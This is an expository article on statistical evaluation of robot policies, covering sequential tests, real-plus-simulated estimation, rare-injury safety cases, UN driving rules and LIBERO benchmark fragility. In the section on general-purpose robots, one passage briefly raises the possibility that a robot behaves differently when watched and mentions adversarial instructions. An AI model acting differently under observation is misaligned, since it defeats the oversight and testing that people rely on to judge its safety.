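Most standard tests keep the chance of a false result to 5% only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance and runs the test once. A team that gets an unclear result after 30 trials therefore can't run ten more and test again without raising that chance. Ten independent checks at 5% each would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false result. Repeated checks on a growing set of trials aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but Snyder and colleagues found in simulations that it still exceeded 5% when they applied a common test this way.

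Their alternative, called STEP, is a sequential test, which lets the team check after every pair of trials. The team first chooses the largest number of trials it is willing to run per policy, $N_{\max}$, and the acceptable risk $\alpha$ of calling the new policy better when it isn't. STEP then spreads this risk evenly over the possible stopping points:

$$\max_{p}\;\Pr\big(\text{new policy called better by trial } n \mid p_0=p_1=p\big)\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{n}{N_{\max}}$$

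The formula sets the true success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ equal because a false result is hardest to avoid when the policies are equally good. With $\alpha$ at 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, the permitted risk grows by 0.1 percentage points per trial. Before testing begins, the software calculates how lopsided the two policies' success counts must be to justify stopping at each point, and early on only a very large lead is enough.

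The researchers applied STEP to results from physical robots to see when they could have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, earlier and later versions of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, one policy with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
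| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo with more and less frequent clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |

When the gap was large, STEP reached a decision without needing most of the trials. For the carrot tasks, even 100 trials per policy weren't enough to reach one. OpenVLA may still be better than Octo, since the lack of a decision doesn't show that the policies are equal. Snyder and colleagues estimated how many trials it would take to detect a difference, assuming the true success rates matched the measured ones. Even an ideal test designed with both rates known in advance would have only about an even chance of detecting it with 200 trials per policy, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance.

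The number of trials needed to tell two policies apart depends on their success rates as well as the gap between them. In a simulated cube-stacking task, one policy never succeeded in 500 rollouts and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP could have separated them after 225 rollouts each, although the gap was much smaller than in the carrot tasks. Results vary much less when a policy nearly always fails than when it succeeds about two thirds of the time.

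STEP handles only trials scored as success or failure, so a team that awards partial credit needs another test. Like the simpler calculations, STEP assumes the trials are independent.

### Toyota's study of large behaviour models

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), is the largest physical study with most of these controls. Large behaviour models are policies trained on many tasks. The team tested whether training such a model further on one task works better than training a policy on that task alone. It ran 1,800 trials on physical two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

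Each policy had 50 physical trials for each task and set of conditions. The team divided these into bundles. In each bundle, an evaluator ran every policy once from the same starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. As in RoboChallenge, a reference image helped the evaluator recreate each arrangement. The team compared success rates with a sequential test and used a stricter threshold when comparing more than two policies.

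It also checked the scoring. A separate group reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials, including some from earlier rounds. In 2.3% of the reviewed trials, the reviewers and the original scorers disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded. This is small compared with the uncertainty from chance, but it could matter when two policies are only a few percentage points apart.

When the team combined results across tasks, the broadly trained models with further training did better than the single-task policies. The results for individual tasks were less clear. Under ordinary conditions, the difference in success rate was statistically significant in only two of three short physical tasks and two of five long ones, which included slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor. When the team scored the long tasks by how many steps the robot completed, the difference was significant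 in four of the five. Partial credit distinguishes a policy that nearly finishes from one that never starts, so the same 50 trials can give more information.

Combining tasks also increases the number of trials, but it produces an average over those tasks. A developer who needs the arm to slice apples still has to look at the result for apples.

The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. That seems reasonable, since many of the differences it found were detectable only with more trials than usual. But the team's own intervals apply only to the particular networks it tested. Training the same kind of policy again with a different random seed could produce a better or worse one, and training and testing many copies of each policy would have been very expensive.

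After the physical trials, the team found that a software error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Because of the cost of repeating the trials, it ran a smaller check in simulation instead. In that check, correcting the error made little difference under ordinary conditions but improved results under unfamiliar ones.

### How SureSim combines real and simulated trials

Because 50 careful trials often aren't enough, a developer would like to add thousands of simulated ones. SureSim, which Badithela and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses the real trials to correct the simulated ones. Pooling the two would be a mistake, because 1,000 simulated trials would outweigh 30 real ones and the combined average would mostly reflect the simulator's errors.

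SureSim applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of easily produced predictions. In astronomy, for example, people might classify a few hundred galaxies by eye while a computer classifies many thousands, and the galaxies classified both ways show how far off the computer's results are. In SureSim, the trusted measurements are physical trials and the predictions are simulated ones.

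The developer first declares the range of conditions the claim should cover and how often each occurs, then draws a large random sample from it. The policy runs in simulation under all the sampled conditions and on the robot under a randomly chosen few. Each physical trial therefore has a simulated partner with the same object and starting position. The simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{average real-minus-simulated difference}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j}_{\text{average of the extra simulations}}$$

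$Y_i$ is the robot's score in paired trial $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated score under the same conditions, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $N$ is the number of extra simulations. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired simulations in the second average, which makes better use of the data.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, however inaccurate the simulator is:

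$$E[\hat\mu] = E[Y]-E[f]+E[f] = E[Y]$$

If the simulator overstates success by 30 points, the paired trials show an average difference of −30 points, and adding that difference to the simulated success rate removes the error. The correction also accounts for differences in how simulated and real trials are scored. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation. One likely reason was that the simulator stopped each attempt at a time limit, while the human evaluators let the robot finish.

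The two $E[f]$ terms cancel only if the paired trials and the extra simulations come from the same range of conditions. Suppose one in five parts at the bench is oily. The simulator predicts 95% success for every part, but the arm succeeds with 85% of clean parts and 55% of oily ones, or 79% overall. If the team uses only clean parts in its physical trials, it will measure a difference of −10 points and estimate an overall success rate of 85%, an error that more simulations wouldn't correct.

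### When simulation helps and when it doesn't

An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. If $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the real scores, a team that uses only physical trials gets an average with a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With the simpler version of SureSim, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the real-minus-simulated difference and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated scores. Running more simulations makes the second term very small but leaves the first unchanged. Simulation can therefore help only if the difference varies less than the real scores do. Since

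$$\sigma_{Y-f}^2=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

this depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the paired scores. If real and simulated scores vary equally, $\rho$ has to be above 0.5. This is a correlation across individual trials of one policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well may still score poorly on it.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a physical Franka arm. They trained a Diffusion Policy to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They also trained $\pi_0$, the general-purpose policy, to put seven objects in a box, and tested it on many more. Each calculation used 60 paired trials, and they repeated it with 100 random selections. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task, with partial credit in between, so the averages below are not success rates.

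| | Diffusion Policy | $\pi_0$, four starting positions | $\pi_0$, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, paired trials | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Average simulated score, extra objects | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Correlation between paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
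| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Physical trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

For Diffusion Policy, the formula gives

$$0.246-0.188+0.174 = 0.232$$

The extra simulations alone would have given an estimate of 0.174, which is too low because the simulator made the policy look worse than it was. The variance the team had to estimate on hardware fell by almost half, from 0.104 to 0.054.

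With $\pi_0$ and three starting positions, the simulated average was only about 5 points below the real one, but simulation added nothing to the physical trials. The policy nearly always succeeded on the robot, so there was little variation to predict, and the few low scores in simulation didn't match the few on the robot. Subtracting the simulated scores from the real ones raised the variance from 0.014 to 0.029.

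The middle column shows why the range of conditions matters. The extra objects came from an online library of 3D models and scored about 5 points lower in simulation than the paired objects, so the formula lowers the estimate from 0.825 to 0.777. This adjustment is correct if the 120 real objects happened to be easier than the range they were meant to represent, but wrong if the library's objects were simply harder than that range. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge they had to assume the two sets were comparable, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

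### Why simulation does not replace the physical trials

With a saving of 25%, 60 paired trials give about as precise a result as 80 physical trials alone. The saving for Diffusion Policy is smaller than the roughly 50% that the drop in variance might suggest, because SureSim's confidence intervals are cautious. They have to hold for small samples and for any pattern of scores between 0 and 1. In this test, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160.

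More simulations wouldn't have narrowed the interval much further. In one test with $\pi_0$, Badithela and colleagues reused objects to increase the number of extra simulations to 50,000, but SureSim's interval stopped narrowing at about 5,000 because there were only 60 physical trials. With the variances measured for Diffusion Policy, a 95% margin of ±2 points would take roughly 520 paired trials even with unlimited simulations, compared with 1,000 physical trials without simulation.

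A better simulator could replace many more hardware trials. When the researchers used one simulator setting in place of the real robot and another as the simulation, the correlation was 0.97 and the variance fell from 0.116 to 0.006. If a simulator matched a real robot that closely, a few dozen paired trials could be as informative as several hundred physical ones. This is the strongest argument that validated simulation can provide most of the evidence. But matching individual trials is difficult, partly because a real robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

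The sim-to-real gap can change from one policy to the next, so each new version also needs its own paired trials. SureSim therefore suits a developer who has chosen a policy and wants to know how well it performs, rather than one still choosing among 50 versions.

For a single small test, saving 20 physical trials may not justify the work of building a simulator, which in this case involved making 3D models of the objects and matching the cameras, table and gripper. A team that already has a simulator would need much less extra work to try this. It could pair each of its first 30 physical trials with a simulated one and compare the two variances, although 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of each.

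The team shouldn't calculate one interval with simulation and one without, then report whichever is narrower, because this would give it more than one chance of a false result, as checking a standard test repeatedly would. A more cautious version of SureSim allows for both calculations by dividing the permitted error between them, with three quarters for the interval that uses simulation and one quarter for the interval from physical trials alone.

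## From task success to safety: rare harms and the combined safety argument

A few dozen trials can give a rough estimate of how often the arm gets a part into the tray, but they would almost never include a serious injury.

Suppose one version of the bench policy fails in 5% of cycles, and every failure is a harmless miss. A second version fails in 1% of cycles, but one in a hundred of its failures traps the worker's finger against the bin. Over 30 trials, the second version would probably look better, with a 74% chance of a perfect record compared with 21% for the first. Its chance of trapping a finger during those trials is only 0.3%, even if the worker is there throughout. But at one cycle every ten seconds, the arm completes 2,880 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so the second version would trap a finger every three or four shifts on average.

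A developer can combine harms of different kinds by weighting each one:

$$H=\sum_k p_k s_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance of harm $k$ in one cycle and $s_k$ is its severity on a chosen scale. If a crushed hand counts as 1,000 times as bad as a bruise, then one bruise per thousand cycles and one crushed hand per million contribute equally to $H$. The total depends heavily on that weight, and it doesn't show how well each rate can be measured. A team could measure the bruise rate in a few days but could hardly measure the crushed-hand rate at all. Sinha and colleagues call for safety metrics that separate failures by severity.

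### Three million cycles without an injury

An arm that works one shift a day for 250 days a year completes 720,000 cycles. If it just met a target of one serious injury per million cycles, it would seriously injure somebody about every 17 months. A thousand such arms would cause about 720 serious injuries a year.

By the rule of three, the number of injury-free cycles needed to support even this target with 95% confidence is

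$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3{,}000{,}000$$

One arm running day and night would take 347 days. One injury during that time would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million cycles.

More arms would shorten the test, but the count is valid only while the system stays the same. A developer who retrains the policy every week would need about 50 arms running around the clock to finish before the next version. The worker would also have to be as exposed to the arm as in normal use. If the true rate were one injury per 100,000 cycles, the whole test would injure about 30 people.

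Running the trials in simulation would avoid injuring anyone. At the speed of the *MANIGUARD* benchmark, three million rollouts would take about 190,000 hours on one graphics processor, or 11 weeks on a hundred. But the resulting limit would apply only to injuries in the simulator. SureSim's correction wouldn't help, because a few dozen paired trials would contain no injuries to compare.

### Formal, statistical and empirical evidence

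Developers therefore need evidence other than injury counts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a June 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, divides safety evidence into three kinds by what each can establish.

Formal evidence is a proof that follows from stated assumptions. An engineer might prove that a filter always keeps the gripper out of a certain zone, given a model of the arm and correct position readings. If an assumption is false, the proof doesn't apply. In the simulated tests where a filter froze the arm, the filter used a default position instead of the real one, so a proof based on correct readings wouldn't have applied.

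Statistical evidence supports a claim about probability, such as an upper limit on the collision rate. It too depends on assumptions, including that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. Empirical evidence is an observation from a benchmark, simulation or case study, without a proof or a probability limit. For example, a new policy might exceed the force limit less often than the old one in the same 50 scenes. This is useful, but Kim and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee anything about other scenes or rare cases.

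The survey also distinguishes safety from robustness, which is how well a policy copes with noise or changed conditions. Robustness counts as safety evidence only when the test connects it to a hazard such as a collision, excessive force or a failed recovery. The bench policy is robust if it still fills the tray in dim light, but to make this a safety result, the team would have to show that the arm also still stops short of a hand.

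Evidence about one component of a system also doesn't transfer to another. Kim and colleagues note that a verified plan doesn't imply safe contact. A planner might correctly establish that the arm should lift a part before moving sideways, but the gripper could still press the part into somebody's palm.

### A safety argument for the bench arm

For the bench arm, the developer might want to claim that when this version of the policy moves these parts at no more than 250 mm/s, the arm seriously injures the worker's hand by pressing on it in fewer than one in a million cycles. A short argument could rest on the claims below. The numbers are illustrative.

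| Claim | Evidence | Kind | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm receives the movement the policy chose | Replay | Empirical | A new arm, gripper or software version |
| The policy's choices near a hand resemble a careful demonstrator's | Offline evaluation | Empirical, and weak | Few recordings with a hand near the arm |
| The team has searched for situations in which the arm hits a hand | Simulation | Empirical | Wrong contact physics, or a simulated worker who doesn't react |
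| The policy proposes stopping in time when a hand comes near | Shadow operation | Empirical | Workers who behave differently around the new policy |
| The arm presses on a hand in at most 1 cycle in 1,000 | 3,000 hardware cycles with a dummy hand and no contact | Statistical | Real hands that move differently from the dummy |
| When the arm does press, the force limit fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 deliberate overloads with no failure | Statistical | A fault that affects the policy and the force limit together |

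The last two claims provide the number. An injury requires the arm to press on the hand and the force limit to fail, so

$$P(\text{injury}) \le P(\text{press})\times P(\text{limit fails}\mid\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Each limit has 95% confidence, so the team can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The hardware trial would take a little over eight hours, compared with 347 days for the direct count, and nobody would have to put a hand near the arm. The first four claims help the team find faults before the hardware trial and choose realistic positions for the dummy hand, but they don't enter the calculation.

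The force limit has to be independent of the policy. For example, a separate safety controller with its own sensors might cut the motors' power when the force gets too high. Tests of the policy cover only the situations somebody thought to test, but the force limit also works when an unfamiliar reflection makes the policy do something nobody has seen before. If the developer retrained the policy, the team would have to repeat the 3,000 cycles with the dummy hand. The force limit would stay in place, though, and the team could keep the results for it as long as the hardware and the range of possible impacts stayed the same.

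That last condition matters because protection can depend on which mistakes the policy makes, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their simulated car. Unlike their monitor, a force limit doesn't have to recognise danger in advance. But a policy that hits the hand faster could injure it before the motors stop, so the claim includes a speed.

Independence is also the easiest assumption to get wrong. Suppose a heavy part makes the arm swing wide and distorts the force reading. If the limit then fails in 1 of every 100 presses instead of 1 in 1,000, injuries become ten times as frequent. The team should therefore run some of the overload tests with the heaviest part, a worn gripper and the arm at full stretch. The force limit also doesn't protect against a part dropped on a foot or a sharp edge that cuts at low force, so each of these hazards needs its own argument.

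### The UN rules on automated driving

The most developed rules for combining stages of testing apply to vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for systems that can do all the driving within declared conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary written before the vote, explains how they differ. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

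The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect in roughly a month, but it was still a draft in the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July. Under the notice, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it should enter into force around 30 January 2027. A UN official also gave January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block the regulation. The template did not need this waiting period, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists it as entering the UN's register on the day of the vote.

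Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must combine results from simulation, track tests and real-world trials in a safety case. An authority or designated assessor reviews the case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system covering how the company finds and handles risks throughout the product's life.

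Simulation counts as evidence only if the tools meet credibility requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the template requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This resembles the declared range that Oefinger and colleagues would require for world models. For the bench, such a document might state that the simulator is valid for dry parts of up to 0.5 kg and has never been checked with oily ones.

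After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report significant safety events. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, which would let investigators examine what the system did before a crash.

These rules leave more to judgement than most product rules do. In March, Japan's representative said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Relying on judgement is probably unavoidable, because no fixed list of tests could cover every road. But two manufacturers could interpret "competent and careful" differently. Shortly before the vote, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance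 and interpretation document*, 2026). The guidance would allow comparison with a model driver as well as approaches based on behaviour.

The governments involved are already discussing gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that identified requirements with no matching way to assess them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A Japanese paper from October raises concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to choosing the vehicle's movements. The concerns are that outsiders can't see how such a model reaches decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Many learned robot policies are also end-to-end, so their developers would face the same difficulties under similar rules.

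Whether a retrained model needs fresh approval is also unsettled. A Dutch proposal on the same site would regulate how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and model changes, without requiring approval for every update. Requiring approval each time could delay a safety fix. But a well-run process is only indirect evidence about the new model, and the rule of three does not take it into account. For the bench arm, one compromise would be to let the developer retrain freely within the force limit but require a new 3,000-cycle trial each time.

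### Is operating experience the only real test?

A sceptic could object that none of this shows how a system behaves in ordinary use. The developer chooses the scenarios in a simulator and the conditions on a test track, and may leave out the ones that matter. Only ordinary use exposes the system to real conditions as often as they actually occur. The UN rules require monitoring after release, which partly supports this objection.

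Learning about rare harms this way takes a long time. CTV News reports an International Energy Agency count showing that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles. The count doesn't show how far the vehicles drove or how often they crashed, but it allows a rough calculation of what a fleet of that size could establish.

Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and each robotaxi drives 100 miles a day. Together, the 8,000 robotaxis would cover 800,000 miles a day. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, they would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take just over a year. But they belong to different companies and run different software. A company with 1,000 vehicles would need more than eight years and would presumably change its software many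 times before then.

A fleet can provide evidence about less serious crashes much sooner. For a type of crash that is 100 times as common, the same company would need only 3 million miles, or 30 days. Using these crashes to estimate deaths would be risky, though, because the ratio of deaths to less serious crashes may differ from that of human drivers. A system that almost never bumps into the car ahead could still make a rare, severe mistake that no person would make.

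Near misses might also give earlier warning. In work summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested near-miss measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUC of 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measures are clearly related to crashes, but an AUC doesn't give the number of near misses per death, and that ratio would have to be established again for each automated system.

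Operating at scale can also expose faults that a small trial would almost certainly miss. If a situation arises once in a million miles, a test car driving 10,000 miles has a 1% chance of encountering it, while the hypothetical fleet would encounter it most days. Some harms arise only when many machines fail at once. One stalled robotaxi is a nuisance, but if a network fault stopped fifty in the same district, they could block an ambulance. A bad update to the bench policy could affect every arm in a warehouse on the same morning, and no test of a single arm would show how the workers would cope.

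These are good reasons to monitor a system after release, but without earlier tests, a developer would have no basis for exposing the first members of the public to it. A regulator can limit exposure while experience accumulates. Since 2022, the European Union has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses, capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. At 100 miles a day, 1,500 vehicles would cover about 55 million miles in a year, which is enough to learn a lot about minor crashes but not about deaths.

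In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set the terms for lifting that cap for one use, automated valet parking. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must pass tests based on listed scenarios. In one, it must stop for the smallest person it can detect, with a test object placed at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The manufacturer specifies that person's size, so an assessor also needs to ask whether the specification covers a small child who has fallen over.

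Parking is simple enough that regulators can list many of the important situations. The bench arm is closer to the parking system than to a robotaxi, because it handles known parts at low speed in one place. A regulator could reasonably require it to pass a list of tests and stay under a force limit. Robots that can attempt almost any task are much harder to regulate this way.

### Safety cases for general-purpose robots

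Several parts of the driving rules would suit a general-purpose robot, whose developer could also write a safety case, document the limits of its simulators and monitor robots after release. Sinha and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation for such robots and note that it is already standard in automated driving.

The declared operating conditions are harder to transfer. A vehicle does one job, and its manufacturer can restrict it to certain roads, speeds and weather. A household robot might cook, do repairs and care for a relative in the same afternoon. Even an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" includes unstated expectations, such as not mixing bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

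The comparison with a competent human also becomes less clear. Regulators can compare a robotaxi with a careful driver because driving has licences, traffic laws and long-standing crash statistics. A general-purpose robot has no equivalent benchmark, so its developer would have to choose one for each task, such as a cook, an electrician or a carer, and would probably find good injury statistics for only some of them.

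Physical limits prevent a smaller share of the harm, since a force limit wouldn't stop a household robot from gently handing peanuts to someone with an allergy. Sinha and colleagues also note that a robot can't avoid a hazard its sensors can't detect, so one without a sense of smell may serve spoiled milk. More trials with the same sensors might reveal that problem but wouldn't remove it.

Monitoring would also miss more harms. A vehicle can record a crash when it happens, but Sinha and colleagues observe that violations of common-sense rules often cause harm only later. If a robot prepares a meal that makes somebody ill six hours later, its log may still record the task as a success. A company that counted only the events its robots recorded would underestimate the injury rate, however many homes it monitored.

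Deliberate misuse further complicates the statistics, because an attacker looks for conditions that the tests didn't cover. A robot could follow a million ordinary instructions safely and still do something dangerous when given a carefully worded one. Sinha and colleagues say that red teaming, in which testers try to cause such failures, is standard for AI systems but still at an early stage in robotics. They also raise the possibility that a robot could behave differently when people are watching. If it did, supervised trials would be poor evidence of how it behaves alone, however many were run.

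A developer could make the problem more manageable by releasing the robot for a few tasks at a time, each with its own safety case, much as the EU began with parking. The robot would then have to refuse everything else, including requests that closely resemble a permitted task. For example, it might be allowed to load a dishwasher but not to put a running blender in it, and the developer would need evidence that the robot can tell the difference.

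## How far a result extends, and how to record its stage

Suppose the bench arm puts the part in the tray in 270 of 300 attempts during a bounded hardware trial. If the developer then tells customers that the arm succeeds 90% of the time, the claim extends the result to the customers' own parts, benches and lighting, and possibly to years of use. Success after one of these changes is only weak evidence of success after the others.

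| Direction | What the developer would be claiming | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | The arm can pick up parts from anywhere in the bin | The policy reaches for the spots where parts lay during training |
| Objects | It can move parts it has never handled | New parts are heavier, shinier or more slippery |
| Instructions | It follows requests worded in new ways | The policy's actions barely depend on the words |
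| Places | It works at another bench | The lighting, background or camera angle differs |
| Tasks | It can also sort or stack parts | The new task needs movements the policy never learned |
| Robot bodies | The policy works on another arm or gripper | Reach, stiffness, grip or braking differs |
| Time | It will still work next year | Joints wear, sensors drift and software changes |

A result covers only the conditions the team sampled. If the team declares a range of conditions and draws from it at random, statistics can extend the result to the rest of that range. Extending it beyond that range requires a separate argument, such as measurements showing that a new part is no heavier or more slippery than the tested ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad to define a range, because they omit variables that directly affect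 performance and risk. It calls for naming, among other things, the permitted tools, loads, kinds of object, workspace, types of contact and distance from people.

### Why 300 trials may count as only 31

Suppose the 300 attempts used ten kinds of part, 30 times each. If the arm drops a smooth washer once, it will probably drop the same washer again, so the thirtieth attempt adds much less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

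$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $m$ is the number of trials with each part, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials with the same part. Each trial shares a part with $m-1$ others, and each of those adds $\rho$ to the variance of the average, relative to independent trials. With a correlation of 0.3,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1+29\times 0.3} = \frac{300}{9.7} \approx 31$$

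For a claim about new parts of the same general kind, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, so the 95% interval around the 90% success rate widens from 86–93% to roughly 75–96%. A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme, since at an average success rate of 90% it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between individual parts' success rates.

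More attempts with the same ten parts would hardly help, because the formula never gives more than $10/0.3 \approx 33$. Using more kinds of parts would help a great deal.

| Kinds of part | Attempts with each | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 31 |
| 30 | 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 3 | 188 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

The correction depends on the claim as well as the data. If the customer will only ever use those ten parts in equal numbers, all 300 trials count in full.

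The team has to estimate $\rho$ from its own results, and $\rho$ can be much higher than 0.3. In the shirt-folding tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in all 15 attempts from three of the starting arrangements and in 3 of 10 from the other two. Those counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, so the 25 trials gave about as much information as six to eight independent trials for predicting success from new arrangements. The estimate is very rough because there were only five arrangements.

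The same problem applies to anything that several trials share, such as a day, an operator or a bench. If all 300 attempts were made at one bench, the team has a sample of one bench and can't estimate how much success varies between benches.

### Benchmark scores and memorised scenes

Simulated benchmarks can run thousands of trials and still sample very few conditions. One example is LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's usual test has the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions change, often by too little for a person to see.

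One study changed the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and backgrounds, and ran three well-known policies 50 times on each task. Policies that had scored above 90% on the ordinary test fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never did, a difference that the ordinary scores had not shown.

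Some of the failures suggest that the policies had learned fixed movements for familiar scenes. A policy told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made the same grasp when the experimenters removed the bottle, and it picked up a tin of soup when they put one in its place. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

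*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how seven kinds of change affected ten policies. The table shows success rates for four of the policies under five of the changes.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
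| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 70.3% |

A developer who relied on the original scores would choose $\pi_0$ over its variant $\pi_0$-FAST, but $\pi_0$-FAST scored about 50 points higher when the camera moved. Small differences in equipment also mattered. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 95.3% on the original tasks, almost the same as the standard version, but only 16.8% after the viewpoint changed.

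A small drop in success doesn't always show that a policy can handle a change. OpenVLA-OFT did well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, and the success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The policy had done well with new wording largely because it ignored the instruction. Similarly, a policy at the bench that always moves the nearest part would pass any rewording test where that part is the one requested, but fail when asked for another.

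Testing each change separately also leaves their combinations untested. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, note that physical conditions multiply rather than add. If two changes act independently, the success rate under both should be

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

where $s_{00}$ is the rate with neither change, and $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one change each. A policy that falls from 95% to 76% under either change alone would succeed about 61% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues use a measure that is zero when this equation holds and negative when the combination adds difficulty of its own.

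Newer systems are much less fragile. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. When the arm's starting pose changed, its policy succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for $\pi_0$ in the 2025 tests. The paper acknowledges that its method alone does not solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements. Nie and colleagues report 99.9% on the original tasks and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus for a system in which a general AI model selects and checks reusable robot skills.

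A 2026 policy therefore may not collapse as the 2025 ones did, but a fall from 99.9% to 92.4% still means that failures rise from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 76 in 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from developers' familiarity with the published changes. Singh and colleagues warn that repeated use of public tasks can reward familiarity with the benchmark, and suggest private or rotating test scenes. As another precaution, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's score under changed conditions with its score under unchanged conditions in the same test software.

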